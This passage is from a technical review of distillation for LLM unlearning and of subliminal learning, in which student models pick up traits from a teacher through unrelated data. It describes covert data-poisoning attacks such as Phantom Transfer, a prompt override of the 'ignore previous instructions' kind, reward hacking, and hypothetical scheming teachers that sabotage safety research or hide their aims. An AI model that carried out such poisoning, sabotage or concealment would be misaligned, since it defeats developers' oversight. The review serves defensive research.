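UNDIAL, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the original language model's logits instead of an incompetent teacher. It subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of the correct next token in the text to forget. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 8 and two other tokens have logits of 4 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. Subtracting 6 from the correct token's logit changes the probabilities to 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02. The student starts as a copy of the model and is trained to match these adjusted probabilities, so it learns to predict another likely token instead of producing nonsense.

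Lee and colleagues included UNDIAL in their comparisons on language and arithmetic, and UNDO was more robust. They point out that UNDIAL also uses distillation but doesn't damage the network first. The result fits their explanation, but the two methods also differ in their targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the damage.

*SHRED* (2026) also lowers logits in a model's own outputs. It leaves the targets for harmless tokens unchanged, which keeps the rest of the model's behaviour stable without a separate set of text for preserving it. According to the paper, this makes the method resistant to overtraining, a common problem with methods that keep raising the loss on unwanted text. This stability helps the developer during unlearning, but it is different from resistance to someone later training the skill back in.

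In another approach, the teacher is a system that would be inconvenient to run for every user. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to adjust the original model's logits as it generates text. To avoid running three models, the developer can distil the combined system into the original model, using only the text to be forgotten. The loss is the reverse KL, with the temperature and the factor T² from the 2015 paper. The student takes less compute to run than the combined system, so the same training both compresses the system and removes the unwanted knowledge.

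The teacher can even be the original model with an added instruction to withhold certain knowledge. In *DUET* (2026), such an instruction reduced a model's score on 500 questions about Harry Potter from 39.99 to 4.52, but the score rose back to 37.62 when the user added a prompt to ignore previous instructions. *DUET* trains a student to imitate the instructed model, and reports that the student resists such prompts better. *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* found the same for a model that handles images as well as text. Its student's score on the forgotten material rose only slightly under a similar prompt.

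These tests show that distillation can turn a fragile instruction into more stable behaviour, but not how the student would respond to changes in its weights. An attacker who fine-tunes the model can use anything left in its weights, including what prompts can't bring out. The oracle experiment suggests that any student that starts from the original weights will relearn quickly, even if its teacher is perfect.

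Whether unlearning needs to last depends on who has access to the model. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee accepts that suppressing a skill may be enough for less severe risks or weaker attackers. Suppression also takes much less compute than distillation.

### Does robust unlearning require damage?

Lee goes further in the same post than the paper does. He suspects that no method can robustly remove a skill from today's models with little compute once they are trained. In his view, a developer must either never teach the skill or damage the network enough to destroy the structure that supports it. He adds that damage does not guarantee removal. The amount needed probably depends on the model's size, its training and the skill, so the developer still has to run relearning tests afterwards.

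*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) presents evidence against this from 50 unlearning runs on WMDP, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack could usually reverse unlearning that had raised the model's loss on other text by more than 0.1%, but unlearning achieved before that point survived. The paper therefore recommends changing the model so selectively that its other abilities hardly suffer, which is nearly the opposite of damaging every weight.

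Lee and colleagues' tests of unlearned models don't refute this claim, because the models they chose were well past the 0.1% limit. MaxEnt had raised the loss on English by about 1.1%, and GradDiff by 2.8%. At a lower learning rate, MaxEnt raised it by only 0.08% and still brought the Korean loss to 11.70, but they chose a different setting for the later experiments. It would be useful to run a relearning test on that gentler model for comparison. The two papers also used different attacks, and unlearning that survives a mild attack may fail after 500 steps at the best of ten learning rates.

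Other researchers have reported progress without distillation. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes MCU, an addition to existing unlearning methods, and compares models that had almost the same accuracy on the unwanted material before the attack. Less knowledge returned with MCU on both data sets, but this doesn't show that MCU removed all of it.

A more basic objection to the relearning test is that the speed of relearning can change a great deal while the model's outputs stay exactly the same, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Suppose that part of a model depends only on the product of two weights. The product is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 8 and 1/8. A small step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which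 is 2 for the equal pair and about 64 for the unequal one. The same step therefore changes the product about 32 times as much for the unequal pair, which can speed up learning or make it unstable.

Language models contain many such products, because their attention layers multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys. Rosati and colleagues used this to re-examine two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one trained on all the data and one on data without hazardous biology. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model answered 68.9% of the training questions correctly and the filtered one 58.5%. When they multiplied the filtered model's query weights by 8 and divided its key weights by 8, it reached 69.3%. A similar change in the other direction increased the number of steps the unfiltered model needed to reach 60% from 125 to 225. The unmodified filtered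 model needed 150.

Lee and colleagues use data filtering as their standard for success, so this result affects how to read their experiments. Slow relearning doesn't prove that a skill is absent, and an attacker might be able to speed it up without extra data. Lee and colleagues' ten learning rates compensate for differences in the scale of the whole network, but not for an imbalance between particular groups of weights.

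Even so, an accidental imbalance seems unlikely to explain their main experiment. The oracle and the student with random weights were trained separately but relearned at about the same pace, while the student with the original weights relearned faster in both language and arithmetic. The simpler explanation is that it was helped by what it had already learned. But the relearning test is better at revealing latent capabilities than at proving their absence, and a developer who relies on it should include attacks that rescale the weights.

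Another solution is to plan for removal during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes Selective Gradient Masking, which confines a chosen subject to designated weights that the developer can later remove. In tests with a bilingual model and with biology articles from Wikipedia, it balanced retaining other knowledge and removing the chosen subject better than data filtering did, and it withstood adversarial fine-tuning, but it requires extra computation. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) takes a related approach for models made up of many smaller networks, called experts. It moves hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can remove, because methods that only change values inside the delivered model leave the suppressed knowledge in its weights.

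Selective Gradient Masking requires the developer to decide what to remove before training begins. Unlearning followed by distillation can start after a finished model turns out to have a dangerous skill, but the developer then has to spend much of the training compute again.

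## Subliminal learning, or traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection to the trait. Developers who filter training data or make a model unlearn a dangerous skill have to recognise what to remove, and in this data they can't. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026 as "Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data". The paper provides the strongest evidence that filtering a teacher's text isn't enough to keep unwanted traits out of a student.

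### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues make a teacher by giving a model a trait, such as a love of owls, through fine-tuning or a system prompt, which is an instruction the model receives before the user's request. The teacher then continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter discards every answer that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers. The student, a fresh copy of the original model, trains on the remaining sequences without the system prompt and then answers questions such as what its favourite animal is. Cloud and colleagues also tried code and written-out reasoning instead of numbers, and misalignment instead of a preference for an animal.

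A rise in the student's preference for owls could come from training on numbers of any kind, so the experiment needs controls. One control student trains on numbers from the original model, which lacks the trait. Others train on numbers from teachers with a preference for a different animal.

The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which outsiders can no longer fine-tune. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) therefore repeated the smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They had each teacher write 30,000 answers, filtered and sampled these down to 10,000, and trained five students on each set. The results confirmed the general finding, though students named a few animals, including elephant, dog and tiger, less often after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those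 animals.

The largest effects came from a new category, politicians. After both had trained only on numbers, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher preferred Trump named him in about 78%.

Harmful traits also pass through numbers. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to make a teacher misaligned, then trained a student on number sequences the teacher generated. The student's answers were misaligned 29.55% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues report that a tendency to hack in agentic tasks can also transfer.

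The effect largely depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen student on data from GPT-4o. This matters for removing unwanted behaviour because the methods that need the least compute start the student as a copy of the teacher, or as a damaged copy.

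### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that share their teacher's starting weights. According to the summary in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), one sufficiently small gradient descent step on any teacher output moves such a student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs.

The core of the argument is short. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ_T the change that gave the teacher its trait. For some training input, let J be the matrix that shows how each output changes when each weight changes, measured at θ₀. If Δ_T is small, the teacher's outputs on this input differ from the student's by about J Δ_T. A student that takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference changes its weights by

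Δ_S ≈ η Jᵀ J Δ_T

Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives the main inequality:

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A positive product means the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. Suppose a model has only two weights and the teacher's change is (3, 1). On an unrelated input, the output rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and falls by 2 per unit of the second, so the teacher's output is higher by 3 − 2 = 1. With η = 0.1, the student changes its weights by (0.1, −0.2). The second weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the product is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the distance to the teacher has fallen from 3.16 to 3.14.

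If the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient step on some loss, the change in its weights, Δ_T, is in a direction that reduces that loss. The student's step then reduces the same loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student never trained on it. The input doesn't have to be related to the trait, because the difference between the teacher's and student's outputs comes from the weight change that produced the trait.

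The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect. If J Δ_T is zero for an input, the teacher's change doesn't show in its outputs on that input, and the student learns nothing from it. The theorem also covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may stop following the teacher's direction, especially if the teacher has moved far from the shared start. A larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but the student may be able to recover only a smaller fraction of that change over many steps.

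The theorem also doesn't cover students with other starting weights, since their outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait. It assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), training with Adam passed on the trait, but training with plain gradient descent did not. A few weights had gradients so large that they dominated the updates, and Adam reduced their influence. So the theorem gives a reason to expect some movement towards the teacher, but it can't by itself explain why language models acquire a noticeable preference.

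### Reading digits after training on noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a much simpler network, an MNIST digit classifier with the usual ten outputs and three extra ones that have no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never trains on a digit, a label or the teacher's probability for any digit.

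Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this experiment 100 times. The students classified 55.28% of the test digits correctly on average, with results ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%. None of the targets in this experiment refer to a digit, whereas the soft targets in the 2015 omitted-digit experiment at least included a probability for the missing 3.

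The student's training leaves the last layer's weights for the ten digits at their starting values, but it changes the earlier layers because the extra outputs depend on them. The teacher's digit weights started at the same values, and its earlier layers learned features that suited those weights. As the student's earlier layers move towards the teacher's, their features therefore also suit the student's untrained digit weights. If the student had started from different values, the features would probably be of little use to its digit weights.

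*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in the same set-up, a shared start is necessary and all the transfer goes through the shared layers. It also explains why the number of extra outputs matters. In a one-step approximation, the teacher's signal passes through a matrix whose rank is at most the number of extra outputs, so three outputs let through only a small part of what a layer of 256 units contains. Random noise works better than real images because it activates the network's features more evenly.

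Kitkana and Arora used their runs to test whether the theorem's mechanism continues beyond the first step. At each step they compared the direction that would improve imitation with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the cosine was positive in 78% of steps. When they removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The weak agreement, repeated over many steps, had been enough to teach the student to recognise more than half of the digits. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a small network, though they caution that other effects may dominate elsewhere.

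### Four explanations for language models

Several research groups have tried to find out what in a list of numbers passes a teacher's preference for owls to its student. Amir Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the cause is entangled tokens. Making one token more probable unavoidably makes some unrelated tokens more probable too, so a particular number may be tied to "owl". A teacher with a preference for owls would produce that number more often, and a student that learned to produce it would also become more likely to produce "owl". If this were the whole explanation, the effect should disappear from data without entangled numbers.

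Blank and colleagues cite experiments by Simon Schrodi and colleagues in which students still acquired the trait from tokens that weren't entangled. Van der Weijden and colleagues examined the numbers from a teacher model that favoured pandas and found no particular number that could account for the preference. A simple classifier trained to distinguish that teacher's numbers from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

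Schrodi and colleagues instead point to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would write the same digit at most positions, so only the few that differ can indicate which teacher wrote the text. Removing those positions from training should therefore prevent the transfer, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it did. The result shows which parts of the data matter, but not how a few unusual digits produce a preference for an animal.

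Blank and colleagues offer an answer based on steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that push a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its internal activations. They measured the average shift that a system prompt such as "You love cats" causes in the teacher's activations, and found that this shift works as a steering vector. The student has no such prompt, so it can best imitate the teacher's numbers by learning a similar shift, which also affects its answers about animals.

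They tested this in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait, even though the teacher still had its system prompt. When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, students trained on its numbers acquired the trait. In a trained student, resetting the activations along the learned direction to their original values removed more than half of the behaviour, so the vector is most of the mechanism but perhaps not all of it.

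This explanation predicts which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared the effect of adding the vector directly with the preference students acquired from training on numbers. The correlation was 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect when added directly, and none of those preferences transferred. The peacock vector was strong, but students did not acquire the preference after two passes through the data, only after longer training.

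It also suggests why a shared starting point matters. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, so a shift that helps one model predict the numbers may not help another. Adding OLMo's own vector to OLMo, a model from another family, made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

Liu and colleagues are more concerned with how the shift builds up. They define a preference gap, which measures how much more probable a sequence y is for a model given the trait prompt s than given K neutral prompts s_k, all with the same request x:

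G(y) = ln p(y | s, x) − (1/K) Σ_k ln p(y | s_k, x)

The average of G over the teacher's own sequences equals the average KL divergence between the teacher's outputs with the trait prompt and with the neutral ones, so this average can't be negative. Individual sequences can have a negative gap, but on average the data favours the trait. Liu and colleagues argue that these small contributions add up and shift the student towards the trait.

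Their explanation predicts that the gap should correlate weakly with a student's movement for single sequences, but strongly when many sequences are combined. In four settings, the correlation between a sequence's gap and the movement it caused in one step was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the data into ten groups by gap and trained one student on each, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's drift after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. Drift was less reliably linked to behaviour. Data with larger gaps produced stronger traits in Qwen students, but the difference was small in Llama students.

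These last three explanations are largely compatible, since a shift in the teacher's activations would change a few of the digits it generates, and a student trained on those digits could gradually learn the same shift. Entangled tokens fit the evidence less well. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared two measures based on entangled tokens with measures based on steering vectors. They trained students on data from teachers with 30 different traits, such as favourite colours, and recorded how each student's preferences for all 30 changed. The effect of adding the teacher's vector to the original model predicted these changes fairly well, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings. Correlations for the entangled-token measures ranged from −0.13 to 0.44. Zhao and Zhong didn't test divergence tokens directly.

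They also found that the student often learns a slightly different trait from the teacher's. A teacher with a preference for emerald raised the student's log-probability for green more than for emerald. In 75% of their tests, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, often a closely related one. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss most of what it learned.

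### Low-rank training and matching prompts

Nief and colleagues deny that subliminal learning is a general property of language models. Most open-weight experiments train students with LoRA, whose rank sets the size of the added matrices. They varied the rank for a teacher that loved wolves. The original Qwen model named a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. Students with the following ranks, trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt, did so in these percentages:

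| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming a wolf | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

Subliminal learning disappeared when all of the model's weights were trained. Blank and colleagues likewise found it only with low-rank training. According to Nief and colleagues, at some ranks the student can't learn the teacher's digits separately from the teacher's preference.

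The wording of the system prompt matters at least as much. A rank-8 student named a wolf in 97.9% of its answers with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, but in 0.9% when the test used the Qwen prompt instead. In students trained with the Qwen prompt, the learned change acted mainly at the word "Qwen", and switching it off at that word removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to pass on a trait. Their title goes too far if it is meant to cover every kind of network, because the MNIST students were trained without LoRA. It may be right about open-weight language models. The GPT-4.1 results can't settle the question because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

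The fragility of this transfer is only partly reassuring for a developer. A student that shows a trait under one system prompt and not under another is much like a model with a backdoor, and a test with the wrong prompt would miss the trait. Whether a trait transfers may also depend on how the student was trained. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and hope that whatever makes it different could protect other models. But Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found that data sets can contain traits that the usual training doesn't pass on. When they trained only the student's embeddings, the vectors that represent its input tokens, traits transferred even to models that had shown no effect under ordinary LoRA. Adding meaningless tokens to the system prompt had the same effect.

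Changing the task doesn't reliably prevent transfer either. Van der Weijden and colleagues replaced the numbers with chess moves and found a similar but weaker effect. They also found that single digits passed on preferences more strongly than three-digit numbers did, though they had expected shorter numbers to leave less room for a hidden signal. Egan and colleagues found transfer through lists of names, minerals and musical instruments, and through summaries of news articles.

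### Paraphrases and other model families

If the trait lies in the exact choice of tokens, rewriting the text might remove it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this with a teacher model that had a preference for one animal and wrote faithful paraphrases of existing text. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. Filtering by meaning would not have helped here, because the text either didn't mention the preference or contradicted it. The teacher and student were the same model in these tests.

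Draganov and colleagues showed that hidden preferences can also pass between model families. Their attack, Phantom Transfer, replaces number sequences with ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. They gave the main teacher, Google's Gemma-3-12B, a system prompt to feel positive about a target such as the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and asked it to keep its answers short.

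Two filters then removed suspicious answers. The first searched for about 100 patterns connected with the target, such as "Parliament" or "sterling". In the second, GPT-5.1-mini was given an explanation of the attack and rated each answer three times. An answer was rejected if any of its ratings indicated a positive attitude to the target. The remaining answers were things like a temperature in Fahrenheit or a sentence turned into the passive.

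Students from several families still acquired the preference. The success rate is the share of questions about the student's favourites that it answers with the target:

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Students trained on answers from the same teacher without the preference scored 0% in every case. The attack also worked on GPT-4.1 and OLMo-2, although GPT-4.1 as a teacher couldn't produce a data set that passed on a preference for Stalin.

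None of the eleven defences that Draganov and colleagues tried on the data stopped the attack consistently. For example, they had another model paraphrase every answer, and they trained a classifier on known poisoned examples. The classifier had to choose between clean data and four targets, and was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Audits of the finished model sometimes detected the attack, but less often in a version where the preference appears only after a password.

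Neither the shared-initialisation theorem nor a steering vector that works in only one model can explain these results. Draganov and colleagues report that one filter removed from the British data a list of party supplies that included "bin liners" and a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful". These examples suggest that many other answers may contain fainter hints, too weak for a filter to detect in a single answer but detectable by any language model across many. Two other results fit this explanation. Open-ended requests, which give the teacher more freedom, passed on the preference much better than requests with few reasonable answers, and the share of poisoned answers mattered more than their number.

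If so, Phantom Transfer may be a different phenomenon from the number experiments. Choosing a teacher from a different model family should greatly reduce the transfer of traits through number data, but it isn't a safeguard when the data is ordinary text.

### Countermeasures and what they need to know

Since filtering the data is unreliable, several groups have tried to control what the student learns from it. Liu and colleagues measure the student's drift c in the direction of the trait and keep it inside a corridor. To the usual cross-entropy on the teacher's text they add the penalty

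λ [ max(0, c − τ_high)² + max(0, τ_low − c)² ]

where τ_high and τ_low are the edges of the corridor and λ sets the weight. Inside the corridor the penalty is zero and the student trains as usual. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, at a small cost in accuracy on the task. To find the direction, however, the developer needs a prompt that produces the trait. The method can block a suspected trait but not an unsuspected one. Inoculation prompting, which adds such a prompt to the training examples, also requires the developer to know the trait.

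Liminal training needs only the original model. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, penalise the student for drifting away from its starting behaviour, using the KL divergence. The penalty has full strength during the first of three passes through the data and then declines to zero, so that the student can still learn the task. Across five models, the average results in percentage points were:

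| | Ordinary training | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in trait after number sequences | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Increase in trait after written-out reasoning | 3.32 | 0.85 |
| Increase in accuracy on mathematics problems | 23.0 | 22.2 |

Some results were weaker than the averages. In Gemma-3-4B, where the trait was strongest after training on written-out reasoning, liminal training reduced the increase from 13.32 to 4.14 points. In Llama-3-8B, it lowered mathematical accuracy by 7.3 points. Kitkana and Arora also tried it on the MNIST network, where digit accuracy fell only from 55.28% to 48.97%. The penalty delayed the learning, which sped up again as the penalty declined. The method may therefore depend on training ending before the student learns the trait anyway.

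Egan and colleagues state that all earlier defences require knowledge of the trait, which overlooks liminal training. Their own method, STIFLE, goes further because it also identifies the trait. It assumes that a teacher's trait affects all of its data in much the same way, whereas useful skills vary from one task to another. The developer has the teacher write data for several tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each. With Δ̄ for the average change in weights and S for the matrix of how the changes vary between tasks, the estimated trait direction is

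û = S⁻¹ Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹ Δ̄‖

In effect, this divides the average change in each direction by the variance in that direction. If the trait's component averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a skill's component averages 5 with a variance of 4, the results are 100 and 1.25. The estimate then points almost entirely towards the trait, even though the skill accounts for most of the change.

The developer can subtract this direction from a student's weights or exaggerate it to see what it does. Egan and colleagues estimated it from nine tasks and applied it to a tenth. In the five tasks they show for owls and butterflies, a moderate subtraction removed the preference without harming performance. A much larger change made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a developer could discover the trait without knowing what to look for.

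STIFLE always returns some direction, whether or not the teacher has a hidden trait, so the developer has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested it on one model, with rank-8 adapters, animal preferences as the only traits, and the same system prompt for every task. They leave open whether it would work for a backdoor.

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, looks for the trait in a single data set. If a system prompt gave the teacher its trait, the original model should predict the data best when given that same prompt. SALVE first optimises a prompt made of arbitrary vectors, then asks the model to put it into words, and keeps the sentences that most improve the model's predictions. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A similar earlier method did so in 7 runs, and seven other methods never did. For data from a cat-loving teacher, SALVE recovered a prompt describing an assistant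 "with a profound love for cats".

SALVE was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt, and it doesn't remove traits. But a developer could reject the data set or, in principle, use the recovered prompt to set up Liu and colleagues' corridor without knowing the trait in advance.

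## Keeping a model's skills while dropping misaligned tendencies

Most defences against subliminal learning need the developer to name or at least guess the trait. This may be impossible with a misaligned model, meaning one that acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Such aims could affect any kind of task, and a capable model might hide them during tests. The developer therefore has no labelled examples to unlearn, unlike in the Korean and multiplication cases.

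In a 2025 blog post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, Ryan Greenblatt suggested a way to keep the skills of a model with misaligned tendencies. The developer would distil those skills into a weaker model that is probably harmless, while trying not to transfer the tendencies.

### A harmless student and selected data

Greenblatt's main example starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The developer trains a copy by reinforcement learning until it is very capable, but suspects that the training has also made it misaligned. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original base model becomes the student. The student trains on written records of the teacher's work, a form of sequence distillation. The student has about as many parameters as the teacher, so the method does not compress the model, and the student should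 end up nearly as capable.

This student starts from weights that predate the misaligned tendencies, unlike the students in most unlearning methods. That helps only if the base model has no coherent bad aims. Greenblatt thinks this is a good assumption for base models not much more powerful than those of 2025. He excludes methods that match the teacher's internal activations or reuse its pruned weights, because they would lose many of the safety benefits.

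The student might avoid the teacher's misaligned tendencies because the developer has more choice of data when training the student. The developer probably had to train the teacher on whatever tasks and examples improved performance most. The trained teacher can demonstrate its skills on almost any task, so the developer can choose the tasks and discard suspicious answers.

Greenblatt illustrates this with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Suppose a model can become capable only by training on tasks where it often does this, and the habit turns into scheming, or secretly working against its developer. The developer could fine-tune the finished model to stop hacking on one range of tasks, which may need few examples. The model might still scheme, but its answers on those tasks would contain few hacks. The developer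 could filter out those hacks and train the student on the remaining answers. If the scheming came only from practice in reward hacking, the student might not acquire it.

Greenblatt argues that filtering out the hacks during the original training would have slowed learning, because many attempts combine a partial hack with something useful. Reinforcement learning also rewards any hack that gets past the filter, so the filter has to be more reliable than one used for distillation.

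Greenblatt expects the procedure to need very little compute compared with the original reinforcement learning. The teacher had to make many attempts to discover what worked, but the student can learn from finished solutions, as DeepSeek's smaller models did from R1's. The developer could therefore repeat the distillation with different data, provided they can tell which attempt worked best.

Skills from pretraining take more computation to transfer. Greenblatt is unsure whether a developer could distil a base model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 using a fifth of the original computation. The method would also become less efficient if future models did much of their reasoning in internal vectors instead of text, because the student would have less text to learn from and would have to work out more on its own.

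Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that a student trained to predict a schemer's text might behave like a random choice among many agents that would all have written the same text, rather than a single agent with a fixed plan. Some of those agents would have poor plans that are easy to detect. The developer could then train the student to imitate people or a weaker, harmless model, and restore its skills with a little more reinforcement learning. Greenblatt warns that this last step could bring the scheming back, because the student would already know how to imitate a capable schemer.

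### How the student could still become misaligned

Some bad examples may be too subtle to filter out. For instance, the training data might have to include the teacher's AI safety research, which the teacher could sabotage in ways that neither an automatic check nor a human reviewer notices. It could also poison the data without doing anything visibly wrong. Greenblatt suggests questioning the student about the examples during training. At first the student is too weak to understand the sabotage, and by the end it may be capable of similar sabotage itself. In between, there may be a period when it understands the sabotage and will still answer honestly. Training on the most suspicious examples last would make this period easier to find.

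The student could also rebuild the teacher's internal structure from data that contains no bad examples. A large body of text contains a lot of information about the model that wrote it, and training might lead the student to compute the text as the teacher does, if that is the simplest way to reproduce it. Subliminal learning gives this worry some empirical support. It also exposes a weakness in Greenblatt's main example, which uses the base model as the student. The base model takes the least compute to train, but it has the same starting weights as the teacher, which is when hidden traits pass on most easily.

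Finally, the teacher might be misaligned because training any sufficiently intelligent model to perform well tends to produce a schemer, not because of particular examples. Training the student would then tend to produce one too, whatever data the developer selects. Greenblatt calls this case "basically hopeless", especially if the result is one coherent schemer.

### Mathematics without the owls

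Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested whether a student can acquire a teacher's skill at olympiad mathematics without its unwanted trait, a preference for owls, wolves or elephants. The teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B with a system prompt to love one of these animals and to fill its answers with that love. The student was Llama-3.3-70B, which has more parameters but was worse at mathematics.

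The teacher's answers were 40% solutions to olympiad problems and 60% replies to ordinary Alpaca requests, because training on the mathematics alone passed on too little of the preference to study. Prasanna and colleagues removed every answer that contained the animal's name or one of 20 related words, along with any that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged. They trained the student with LoRA for 1,000 steps of 16 examples each, then gave it new olympiad problems and asked it to name its favourite animal in one word.

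With no countermeasure, the student's mathematics score rose from 40% to about 77%, and it named the teacher's animal in 34% of its answers, up from 1%. About 15% of the gain in mathematics came from learning the required answer format. The untrained student often put a correct answer in the wrong kind of brackets, and more lenient marking raised its starting score to 46%.

The most effective change was also the simplest. Prasanna and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same but used fewer distinct examples and repeated them more often. When the student saw 1,000 examples 16 times each instead of 16,000 examples once, it named the animal in only 2% of its answers and was just as good at mathematics. They also tried three kinds of paraphrasing, with Llama doing the rewriting. The results, averaged over the three animals, were:

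| Training data | Teacher's animal named | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | 1% | 40% |
| 16,000 examples, once each | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, 16 times each | 2% | no loss |
| Requests paraphrased, answers unchanged | 22% | 78% |
| Answers paraphrased a few paragraphs at a time | 11% | 73% |
| Answers paraphrased whole | 5% | 53% |

Rewriting whole answers removed most of the preference but also about two thirds of the gain in mathematics. Llama tended to shorten long solutions and replaced some of the reasoning that made the teacher's solutions useful for training with its own wording. Rewriting the answers in chunks of about 1,400 characters reduced that loss. Paraphrasing only the requests left the solutions intact, but much of the preference remained.

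Prasanna and colleagues also replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the teacher's answers with the student's own. This lowered both the preference and the mathematics score, so it was no better than distilling less.

They suggest that a student that sees the same examples repeatedly memorises their wording instead of picking up the faint signals they share. This is plausible, since Liu and colleagues found that such signals are weak in any one sequence and reliable only across many. But Prasanna and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear, and the training curves were odd, since the preference rose and then fell with 8 or 16 repetitions.

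Repetition could also make other faults worse. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the student learned a working backdoor from a few triggered requests only after many passes through the data. Repeating a small data set may therefore weaken a trait spread thinly across the text but strengthen one that appears openly in a few examples. The developer would have to check those 1,000 examples carefully, though this is easier than checking 16,000.

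### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait while the student trains on the teacher's answers, then removes the prompt afterwards. The developer intends the student to associate the trait with the prompt instead of adopting it as its normal behaviour. According to Prasanna and colleagues, Daniel Tan and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can inhibit subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues' work on steering vectors suggests how this could happen. If the teacher loves owls and the prompt already shifts the student's activations towards owls, the student can predict the teacher's text without learning that shift in its weights.

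Prasanna and colleagues compared six prompts:

- an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant
- a meaningless passage of "Lorem ipsum"
- a statement that the model loves animals in general
- a statement that it loves a fictional animal, such as the owl Hedwig
- the animal's name three times
- a statement that it loves that particular animal

The prompts did not meaningfully change the gain in mathematics. The more precisely a prompt described the preference, the more the preference fell, and the vaguer prompts did not suppress it. At its best, inoculation prompting was about as good a compromise as repeating examples.

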